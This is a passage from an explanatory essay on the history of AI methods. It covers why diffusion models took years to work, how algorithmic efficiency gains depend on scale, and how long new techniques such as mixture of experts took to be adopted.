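They also fixed the noise schedule and the spread of each step, which Sohl-Dickstein's group had trained. The bound then becomes a weighted sum of squared errors in the predicted noise. Their final change was to drop the weights, leaving

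loss = |ε − predicted ε|²

Training became very simple. The program picks an image, a random step and some random noise, mixes the image and noise using the formula for x(t) at that step, and trains the network to predict the noise. Blopig's *A timeline of sampling methods of diffusion models* credits Ho's group with turning the 2015 construction into a method that trained reliably.

With the schedule above and the variance of each step set to β(t), the full bound weights an error at step 2 about 50 times as heavily as the same error at step 500. The noise at step 2 changes a pixel by about two brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, while at step 500 the network has to infer what the picture shows. The simplified loss drops these weights, which shifts the emphasis of training toward the harder task.

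The table shows how the choices affected the quality of generated CIFAR-10 images. FID compares the statistics of an image classifier's representations of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| What the network predicts | Objective | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and spread of the previous step | Full bound | 23.69 |
| Centre, with fixed spread | Full bound | 13.22 |
| Centre, with fixed spread | Plain squared error | Training unstable |
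| Noise, with fixed spread | Full bound | 13.51 |
| Noise, with fixed spread | Simplified loss | 3.17 |

The last two changes cut FID by a factor of four without a larger network, but only when combined. Predicting the noise made no real difference under the full bound, and removing the weights from the bound while still predicting the centre made training unstable.

A researcher who judged models by likelihood, the 2015 standard, would have rejected the simplified loss. It lowered likelihood, raising the number of bits needed to encode each colour value from 3.70 to 3.75. Ho and colleagues also found that more than half of those bits described details too fine to see.

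The comparison has some weaknesses. The group trained each final version once and reported its lowest FID during training. They also tuned most settings for picture quality on CIFAR-10, which may have favoured the version they recommended. These choices could easily explain the difference between 13.22 and 13.51, but they are unlikely to explain the drop to 3.17.

### How much was the network?

The 2020 network had 35.7 million weights and used a U-Net design, which shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and directly connects layers of equal resolution. It also had residual connections, normalization and some attention layers. The U-Net and residual networks date from 2015, this type of attention from 2017, and this type of normalization from 2018. Every version in the table used this network, so the comparison shows how much the objective helped in 2020 but not how much it would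 have helped in 2015.

The newer network accounted for part of the progress. Even when trained on the full bound, it reached an FID of 13.22, better than the 14.73 of BigGAN, a leading adversarial network from 2018 that had the help of class labels. Good weights were evidently not enough by themselves, since Song and Ermon had weighted their noise levels much as the simplified loss does but reached only 25.32 with a different network and a hand-tuned sampling procedure.

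The 2015 and 2020 models can also be compared by likelihood. Ho's group list the 2015 model at 5.40 bits per colour value, but this seems to be the original paper's figure, which is on a different scale where higher is better and each pixel's three colours are counted together. That is 1.8 bits per colour. CIFAR-10 brightness values have a standard deviation of about 64 levels, or 2⁶, so the equivalent on the newer scale, where lower is better, is 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 bits. The 2020 network trained on the full bound scored 3.70 bits. Since both models were trained for likelihood, the improvement must have come largely from the network, the fixed spread and better training.

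Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the 2015 network with the simplified loss. An FID near 3 would mean that the objective alone had held the method back, while an FID above 20 would mean that the method had also needed a better network.

### Was a 2015 computer fast enough?

Training the CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours on eight cores of Google's TPU v3, which Ho's group considered similar to eight NVIDIA V100 graphics cards. This took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, eight times AlexNet's total. One of the $1,000 gaming cards of 2015, running at half its maximum speed, would have taken about 13 days. AlexNet's two cards would have taken about six weeks.

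Other image generators already used budgets of this size, including PixelCNN models, which generate a picture one pixel at a time, and Progressive GAN, an adversarial network that starts with small pictures and gradually adds detail.

| Image generator | Year | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN, ImageNet pictures | 2016 | 60 hours on 32 GPUs |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | 2017 | About 5 days on 8 GPUs |
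| Progressive GAN, faces 1,024 pixels wide | 2017 | 4 days on 8 GPUs |
| BigGAN, ImageNet pictures | 2018 | 1 to 2 days on 128 to 512 TPU cores |
| Ho and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 10.6 hours on 8 TPU cores |
| Ho and colleagues, bedrooms 256 pixels wide | 2020 | 12.6 days on 8 TPU cores |

PixelCNN++ is the fairest comparison, because it was trained on the same images and Ho's network is derived from it. It was trained on eight GPUs of the 2015 type, which could have trained the diffusion model on those images in under two days and the bedroom model in about a month and a half.

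Generating pictures was a bigger problem. An adversarial network produces a picture in one run, while a diffusion model takes 1,000 runs. Measuring FID requires 50,000 pictures. Ho's machine could generate them in under an hour, but a single 2015 card would have taken about two days. That would have slowed experiments without making them impossible.

A program can train the 2015 model on one random step at a time, because the 2015 bound already had a separate term for each step and the formula for x(t) gives the noisy picture at any step directly. Training therefore doesn't require simulating thousands of steps, as Song and Ermon had claimed when they called the method "not very scalable".

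### The rival method

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns random numbers into pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) shows that the best possible second network outputs

p_real/(p_real + p_generated)

for each picture. If a picture is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the answer is 0.75. Training pushes the first network towards pictures for which the answer is 0.5.

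GANs appeared a year before diffusion models and kept improving. On CIFAR-10, the FID (lower is better) of leading GANs trained without class labels fell from 36.4 in 2017 to 21.7 in 2018 and 3.26 in 2020. Researchers had little reason to choose diffusion, which took 1,000 runs of the network to produce a blurry image when a GAN could produce a sharp one in a single run. Five years after the 2015 paper, Ho's group still knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality samples.

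A lack of interest probably slowed diffusion models somewhat, but researchers did work on similar methods. Song and Ermon describe two from 2017 that learned to remove noise step by step. The inventors of both, like Sohl-Dickstein's group, trained their models on a likelihood bound, and the pictures tended to be blurry. More researchers doing the same thing would not have helped unless one of them had questioned the training objective. Every part of the 2020 system was available by 2017 or 2018, so a larger community might have saved two or three years.

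Some useful mathematics also went unnoticed for years after the control theorist Brian Anderson published it in 1982. In late 2020 Yang Song's group built on his result, describing diffusion as a continuous process whose reverse depends on the data only through the score. The simplicity of the reverse equation surprised Song and his co-authors, according to *Diffusion Without Tears*, Bain Capital Ventures' introduction to interviews with several of the researchers.

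### The products of 2022

The best GANs still led in 2020 on pictures larger than CIFAR-10's, with an FID of 2.65 for bedrooms against 4.90 for Ho's largest model, and 3.86 for churches against 7.89. Ho's network also could not follow written instructions. Image generators that could, including DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022.

These products depended on far more compute and data. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s, or roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, over 10,000 times as much as the CIFAR-10 model. A thousand gaming cards from 2015 would have taken about half a year to do the same training. The model learned from about two billion captioned web images and used a text network to process prompts, which OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

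Better methods kept the cost down. Stable Diffusion first compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a table with 48 times fewer numbers, then runs the diffusion process on the table. To make pictures match their captions, it predicts the noise once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_without + w·(ε_with − ε_without)

If the model predicts 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a typical guidance weight of w = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. A reformulation largely explains the five-year wait for good small pictures, while compute and captioned data explain much of the further wait for a public product.

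### Other prediction targets

*Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, by Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), describes Ho's noise-prediction method, score-based models and the newer flow matching as the same recipe with different prediction targets. Flow matching commonly mixes an image x(0) with noise ε along a straight line, x(t) = (1 − t)·x(0) + t·ε, and predicts the difference v = ε − x(0). For a pixel of 0.5 and noise of 1.5, v is 1.0 and the halfway point, at t = 0.5, is also 1.0. Subtracting half of v from the halfway point recovers the pixel's value of 0.5.

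The targets are interchangeable in theory, but some can be much harder to learn than others. Ho's group tried predicting the clean image early on and got worse pictures. In November 2025, Tianhong Li and Kaiming He found that plain Transformers that process large blocks of pixels worked when predicting the clean image but failed when predicting the noise. Real images vary in relatively few ways, while noise varies independently in every pixel, so a network with too few units to carry all the noise can still represent the image.

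## Why small experiments can miss a good method

A researcher with a few gaming graphics cards could have tested most of the changes that made diffusion models work. Other methods are harder to judge on a small machine because their advantage over older ones grows with compute. Even a fair test on a small network can miss that advantage, and it may go unnoticed for years until someone tests the method on a large enough network.

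### Compute-equivalent gain at different scales

When AlexNet's creators found that rectifiers trained a network about six times faster than tanh, they measured a compute-equivalent gain of about six at one scale. The gain might be different at another scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C). An improvement is scale-dependent if f changes with C.

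Suppose the old method's error is 1/C^(1/4) and the new method's is 10/C^(1/2), where C is compute in arbitrary units. To match the old method's error at C units, the new method needs 100√C units, so f(C) = C/(100√C) = √C/100.

| Compute | Old method's error | New method's error | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 10 |
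| 100,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 100 |

A laboratory with only 1,000 units would reject the new method, even if it repeated the experiment more carefully. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both methods' curves are straight lines, and the method with the steeper line eventually performs better. If the lines are parallel, f is constant and a single test at any size can measure it.

A method can do worse than its rival on small datasets and still do better on large ones. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a neural translator and a phrase-based one on increasingly large portions of the same English-Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the phrase-based system scored 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. They varied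 the amount of data, but training on more text also takes more compute.

### Accounting for ten years of progress

Gundlach's group at MIT FutureTech wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million weights, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200.

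| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the original ones | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Reversing four post-2017 changes at once removed a gain of only 1.33x, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.55x. A modern Transformer beat an LSTM by 7.9x, against a predicted 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts do not fit it. Removing one part at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each part contributed.

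A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000, so the group next trained networks of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They fitted each family with

loss = 1.9 + A/C^α

where 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017 parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
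| Transformer with modern parts | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The curves fitted to the two Transformers have similar slopes, so they imply that the gain from modern parts only roughly doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, while the gain over the LSTM grows about ninetyfold.

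The other large change that depended on scale was in how to divide a compute budget between more weights and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a budget ten times larger should go to training a model with 5.4 times as many weights on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2, and trained a model called Chinchilla on this rule. Gundlach's formula puts the two rules within about 1% of each other in efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the group's figure for a notable model of 2023, Kaplan's rule takes 3.7 times as much compute as DeepMind's for the same result, and at 10²⁴ FLOP it takes about 18 times as much. Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the test models.

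For 2023 budgets, the group estimates a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, a 3.7-fold gain from changing to the Chinchilla rule, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. These gains multiply to about 3,360, so the group compares their logarithms. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88% of the sum of the logarithms.

Small laboratories gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group estimates that better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give.

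The rate of progress also depends on the method used as the baseline. Suppose a company builds a larger Transformer of the same design every year. Its efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against other Transformers of that design.

### The limits of the extrapolation

The group's largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the rule of six operations per weight, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. The estimated total gain is 3,360, but changing the difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer by 25% either way, with the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

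The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its error signals travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer trained on passages of 128. This difference could matter more in larger networks, and the group acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. Hochreiter's xLSTM, which the study leaves out, kept up with Transformers at sizes up to 7 billion weights, so the poor scaling may come from the old LSTM design rather than from recurrent networks in general.

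The estimate for "everything else" is uncertain too. It includes a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains that grow with compute. The 22,000-fold estimate may also be too high. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting a bias in the historical data could lower it by about a factor of ten, to below the group's own total.

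The Transformer also had an advantage in the small experiments. An LSTM needs roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach the 5.3 loss, about twice the compute of Bengio's 2003 run, and the Transformer was almost eight times as efficient at that point. The fitted curves cross only near 10¹³ FLOP, about a month of computing on the 1990 desktop, and extrapolating them that far down is risky too. Sun and Iyyer found, though, that the advantage can nearly disappear with very little training text.

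### Sorting methods by the compute they need

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, divides seven methods into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. The researchers estimated most of the gains from published results and tested five of the methods themselves, on networks with about 50 million and 110 million weights. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay by one of the study's co-authors, gives the size of the test model as 165 million weights.

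Three of the methods change what attention computes or how the chip computes it. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values across all of a layer's attention heads. FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory.

| Method | Class | Published gain | Measured, 50 million | Measured, 110 million |
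|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
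| Last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues say these results confirm their classification, but the support is weak. The methods they classed as scale-dependent only caught up with the baseline. The combined gain from the methods they classed as scale-independent fell by almost half when the network doubled in size, so by Gundlach's definition that gain is scale-dependent too. Training also stopped after 50,000 of roughly 600,000 steps, and some of the methods may only have sped up the early part of training.

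The figures of 0.96 and 0.93 are probably wrong. Both networks reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition means a gain of at least 1. Sparse attention's lowest loss was 3.418, close to the 3.398 of rotary codes, which had a gain of 1.35. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful when the network doubled in size, which would be better evidence of scale-dependence than any in the study.

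Another weakness is that the team classified methods from the literature. A comparison published at one scale gives only one value of f, so it cannot show whether f changes with scale. Josephson explains that the team also looked at which methods appeared only in the largest models, but companies may use a method in large models for reasons other than training efficiency. Multi-query attention, for example, hardly affects training efficiency and mainly saves memory when a finished model is running.

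Small experiments can also favour a method that fails at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but became harmful when compute was high enough.

### Gwern's explanation for the delay

*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft by the pseudonymous writer gwern for the newsletter *2019 News*, uses scale-dependence to explain why neural networks took so long. When compute and data are scarce, researchers can always get better results by building knowledge of the problem into a program. Such programs tend to improve least with scale, but nobody can see this while the machines are small. General methods such as neural networks look worst then, so they lose funding and researchers. With little research they keep performing badly, and people stop checking whether cheaper computers have made them work better. The draft calls this cycle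 an "epistemic trap".

Gwern argues that with the right techniques, someone could have produced impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier. But finding those techniques required many failed runs, and nobody would pay for failures on a supercomputer. Progress had to wait until researchers could do repeated trial and error on a single graphics card.

Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes the same pattern among more recent methods. Some of the old papers gwern reread had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but their models had too little data and compute and lost to adjusted convolutional networks.

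N-gram models beat neural networks for years by using far more text, which fits the idea that small experiments can miss a good method. Handwritten digit recognition is a poor example of this, because most researchers preferred other methods even though convolutional networks did best.

### Was an earlier start possible?

The draft concludes that neural networks would not have won in the 1970s in any alternative history, and that inventing convolutions or backpropagation earlier would have made little difference. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because even the workstations of 1989 were far from able to train AlexNet.

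Researchers could have tested better starting weights, training on shifted images, and dropout on the ordinary machines of about 1990, so the limits of small experiments do not explain why dropout took until 2012. Those limits better explain why residual connections came late, because the problem that residual connections fix became obvious only in networks with dozens of layers.

Gwern's own later essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), also weakens the claim. It argues that large recurrent networks would probably have worked as well as Transformers, but needed more compute and data than anyone was willing to risk. If the obstacle was willingness, researchers could have started earlier. The essay also quotes Sutskever, who said that the ideas were all there but labelled data, compute and conviction were missing.

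The same essay describes a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that supports gwern's argument about money. Moravec predicted that powerful enough supercomputers would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. The forecast fits both ASCI Red, the nuclear weapons computer that could have trained AlexNet in 1997, and the computer that did train AlexNet, which the essay estimates cost about $1,500. It also shows that someone could expect progress despite the poor results of the time by projecting the price of computing.

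The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than gwern's. More interest might have brought AlexNet forward by two to seven years, and pretrained language models by up to six, but not by several decades.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

One way out of the trap is to use small experiments to measure how quickly each method improves. In 1993 Corinna Cortes, Larry Jackel, Vladimir Vapnik and two colleagues at Bell Laboratories proposed doing this to avoid training poor networks on a full dataset. They trained each candidate on several smaller sets and fitted the test error with

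error = a + b/n^α

where n is the number of examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curve predicts the error on the full set, so a laboratory can spend its computer time on the most promising candidate.

In the earlier toy example, runs of 100 and 1,000 units would be enough to estimate where the two error curves cross. Over that range, the old method's error falls from 0.32 to 0.18 and the new method's from 1.0 to 0.32. At 100 units, the new method has 3.2 times the old one's error, and each tenfold increase in compute divides that ratio by 1.8. Two such increases bring the ratio to 1, so the curves should cross at 10,000 units. Gundlach's group detected the Transformer's steeper slope in much the same way, with three days of final experiments on eight graphics cards.

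Extrapolating from small runs works only if the method already trains properly. In 1993, a deep network with bad starting weights would have produced a discouraging curve, and extending it would have made deep networks look hopeless. Small runs can also give the wrong slope, as happened with Kaplan's rule.

Josephson reports that the researcher Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading companies now call an experiment small even when it uses dozens or hundreds of NVIDIA H100 chips. At typical efficiency, a hundred of these chips perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, over ten thousand times as much as Gundlach's largest run. By Gundlach's formula, a run of that size is enough to show that Kaplan's rule takes more than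 twice the necessary compute.

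## Whether lags have shortened since 2012

Lags seem to have shortened since 2012, but recent lags would look short even if nothing had changed, because a method invented in 2016 could not yet have taken 20 years to pay off. Of the six methods compared at the start, the five invented before 2012 took 15 to 26 years to pay off, and diffusion models took five. Many methods published since 2012 came into large-scale use within about a year. One reason to expect shorter lags is that a company that can put a hundred chips on one experiment should recognise a good method sooner than a university laboratory could in 1990.

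### Eleven methods published since 2012

The table gives the time from a method's first public description to its first known use in a leading system. Adoption is an easier standard to meet than payoff, since companies can adopt a method that does not clearly beat its rivals. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The publication dates for the Transformer, rotary position codes and FlashAttention come from that catalogue.

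| Method | Published | First large-scale use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | July 2012 | AlexNet, October 2012 | 3 |
| Attention | September 2014 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 24 |
| Adam | December 2014 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 21 |
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | ResNet, December 2015 | 10 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 12 |
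| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 29 |
| Rotary position codes | February 2021 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |
| Group relative policy optimization | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 |
| Muon | December 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 |

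The median lag is 12 months and the average is 17. Learning from human preferences took longest. Its inventors tested it on video games and simulated robots, before language models were good enough to benefit from it. Multi-query attention, which mainly saves memory, was adopted slowly partly because the 2019 tests used mostly small models with memory to spare, as Josephson notes.

Muon, like Adam, is a rule for updating a network's weights during training. A training step usually changes a table of weights much more in some directions than in others. Muon makes these changes roughly equal, even if their strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1. By June 2026 developers had used it to train GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as well as Kimi K2, according to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026). Muon has been widely adopted, but whether it has paid off is less certain.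 The same paper says it is still unclear when such methods beat AdamW, the usual choice, and finds that Muon tends to make fast early progress and then slow down.

### Mixture of experts, 1991 to 2024

A mixture of experts consists of several networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each one contributes:

y = G₁(x)·E₁(x) + G₂(x)·E₂(x) + …

Here E₁(x) is the first expert's output for input x, and G₁(x) is the weight the gate gives it. If a gate scores four experts at 2, 1, 0 and −1, a softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and all four experts have to run. If the program keeps only the two experts with the highest scores, their weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two don't have to run. A model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one word.

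Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton described mixtures of experts in 1991. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) explains that each early expert was an entire network, so the result resembled averaging several models. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a larger network, but they still ran every expert, so they saved no computation.

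Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the savings real by running only a few experts at a time. They listed the obstacles that had held such methods back:

- GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program.
- Each expert sees few examples at once, which wastes a GPU's capacity. If the gate picks 4 of 256 experts for each of 1,024 examples, an expert gets 16 on average.
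- Sending data between chips can take longer than the calculation.
- Training may need extra penalties to control how the gate chooses.
- Earlier tests used image sets of at most 600,000 pictures, too few to train a very large model.

Most of these obstacles come from the hardware or the data, but the gate itself also tended to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts then trained faster, which made the gate even more likely to choose them. Shazeer's group added a penalty for uneven use.

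"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" reported that a model with 4,096 experts between two LSTM layers had 24% lower perplexity than a model with four experts, with about the same computation per word. The large model that used the least computation slightly beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the text. It trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs, using about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1.4 times AlexNet's total. But its 4.3 billion weights would fill about 17 gigabytes of memory, and AlexNet's two GPUs had six in total. A laboratory in 2012 could have done the computation more easily than it could have provided the memory and fast connections.

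Hinton co-authored both the 1991 and 2017 papers, so nobody had to rediscover the idea. Even so, Fedus and colleagues describe the next few years as relatively dormant, because researchers turned to the Transformer. Google put experts into Transformers in 2020 and 2021, and one design, the Switch Transformer, trained four to seven times as fast as comparable ordinary models. Researchers still had reason to hesitate, because a version with 1.6 trillion weights adapted poorly to tasks that required reasoning, and a 2022 study extrapolated that the benefit would disappear in very large models. But that study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which may have been too few.

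Llama 3, released in 2024, did not use a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released that December, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. In early 2026, nearly all the large models covered in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) were mixtures of experts.

The lag to 2024 is 33 years measured from the original idea, 11 from the first layered version, and seven from the first version that saved computation on a large scale. Barnett's catalogue lists DeepSeek's own variant, dated January 2024, and measuring from that date would make the lag less than a year. A catalogue of recent refinements can make an old method appear to have succeeded quickly.

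### Long lags that nobody can see yet

Suppose lags have always been spread evenly between 0 and 20 years, with an average of 10, and in 2026 someone lists every method that has succeeded so far. A method invented in 2016 can be on the list only if its lag was 10 years or less. The listed methods from 2016 therefore have an average lag of 5 years, and the slower half of that year's methods are missing.

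| Year invented | Longest lag visible in 2026 | Average lag on the list | Methods missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 years | 10 years | none |
| 2011 | 15 years | 7.5 years | 25% |
| 2016 | 10 years | 5 years | 50% |
| 2021 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 75% |

The average lag seems to fall to a quarter of its original length in fifteen years, although nothing has changed. Statisticians call this right truncation. Epidemiologists meet it when they estimate delays during an outbreak, because cases with long delays are not yet in their records. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring right truncation can make the average delay look too short.

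The best correction is to start from publications instead of successes. A list of every promising method published in 2016, used or not, would keep the slow ones as cases still waiting. Survival analysis, which doctors use to account for patients still alive when a trial ends, can then estimate what share of methods reach large-scale use within a given number of years. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) applied it to the time before a patent or code repository first used an AI paper, and found that repositories used papers much sooner than patents did. The same analysis would be harder for large-scale use because there is no agreed list of promising methods that failed.

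If only the successes are known, older methods can be used to estimate how many long lags are missing among newer ones. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) gives a two-step procedure of this kind for infection data. Suppose the list has 20 methods from 2006, half with lags under ten years and half over, and 10 methods from 2016, all with lags under ten. If the short lags average 5 years and the long ones 15, the plain average is (20 × 5 + 10 × 15)/30 = 8.3 years. The correction takes the share of short lags from the 2006 group alone, which is one half, and gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 years, the right answer.

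This procedure assumes that the 2016 methods will have as many long lags as the older ones, which is the point in dispute. To test for a change, one can compare only the lags of up to ten years in both groups. If nothing has changed, they should average 5 years in each group. A lower average for the newer group would suggest that lags had shortened at least among methods that pay off within ten years.

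If lags still ranged from 0 to 20 years, the eleven methods in the earlier table would have an expected average lag of about 4.2 years by December 2026, given their publication dates. Their actual average is 1.4 years. Under this simple assumption, truncation alone does not explain the short lags. But the eleven are well-known successes rather than a random sample, and methods often become well known because leading systems adopted them early.

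### What researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured how long AI methods in general take to get from publication to large-scale use. Among the nearest is *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020), which traced 5,118 methods through papers from 2005 to 2019 and found that they spread to new datasets faster over time. Researchers were therefore trying methods on more problems sooner, which does not necessarily lead to products.

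*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and reports that knowledge spread significantly faster over time in all five areas of AI it compares. One of its measures is citation speed. But the field also grew enormously, and when more people write papers, citations arrive sooner even if ideas spread no faster. The study may also exaggerate the change if it leaves out recent papers that have not yet been cited.

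Citations are also slow to reflect a change. In computer vision, according to *Citations Are Late* (2026), the share of papers using deep convolutional networks rose from zero in 2010 to about 79% in 2019. The text of the papers showed researchers disputing the old hand-designed features by early 2013, almost five years before anyone could have calculated a standard five-year citation measure for AlexNet's generation of papers.

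Another way to measure lag is to take each method's age when Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used it. The median age, by Barnett's dates, was about two years and four months, and only one of the 36 methods was more than ten years old. Working backwards from a finished model avoids some of the truncation but favours young methods, because researchers publish more methods every year. Suppose half of all methods have a lag of one year and half a lag of ten, and the number published each year grows tenfold in nine years. A model built today would then use ten fast methods for every slow one, and their average lag would be 1.8 years instead of 5.5.

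Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimate in *How do new technologies diffuse* that adoption lags for technology in general fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The comparison with neural networks is loose because the study covers how 31 technologies spread between countries. Technologies invented after 2000 also have not had 50 years to spread, so the data cannot yet show lags that long for them.

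### Why adoption may have become faster

Shared software removes much of the work of trying a new method. LeCun and Bottou spent about six months writing a network simulator in the 1980s. PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, now includes the Muon optimizer, with an option that lets users keep the settings they tuned for AdamW, another optimizer. Researchers also post papers and code online before a journal or conference accepts them, so others can try new methods sooner.

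Many inventors of new methods now work at the companies that have the computers to run them. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found in *Who is leading in AI?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large fraction of the methods behind language models. In Barnett's catalogue, 29 of the 36 methods came from industry. Hinton had to tell a conference audience to buy graphics cards, but a researcher at one of these companies can persuade a colleague to try a method in the next large model.

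Some methods also suit the chips that companies already own. Muon evens out its steps using mainly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention, so a company only has to check that it runs faster, without training a large model to see whether it harms accuracy. The same is true of 13 methods in Barnett's catalogue.

A new method's fit with existing models and software can be partly luck. *Dion* (2025) estimated that Muon's extra calculation would become a bottleneck in a model the size of Llama 3's largest, which has 405 billion weights. Three months later Moonshot used Muon in Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. According to *Dion3* (2026), this worked because Kimi K2 divides its weights among many small experts, which keeps each table of weights small, and because older software happened to store the weights in a convenient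 way. Later versions of that software stopped storing them that way.

### Refinements, new architectures and secrecy

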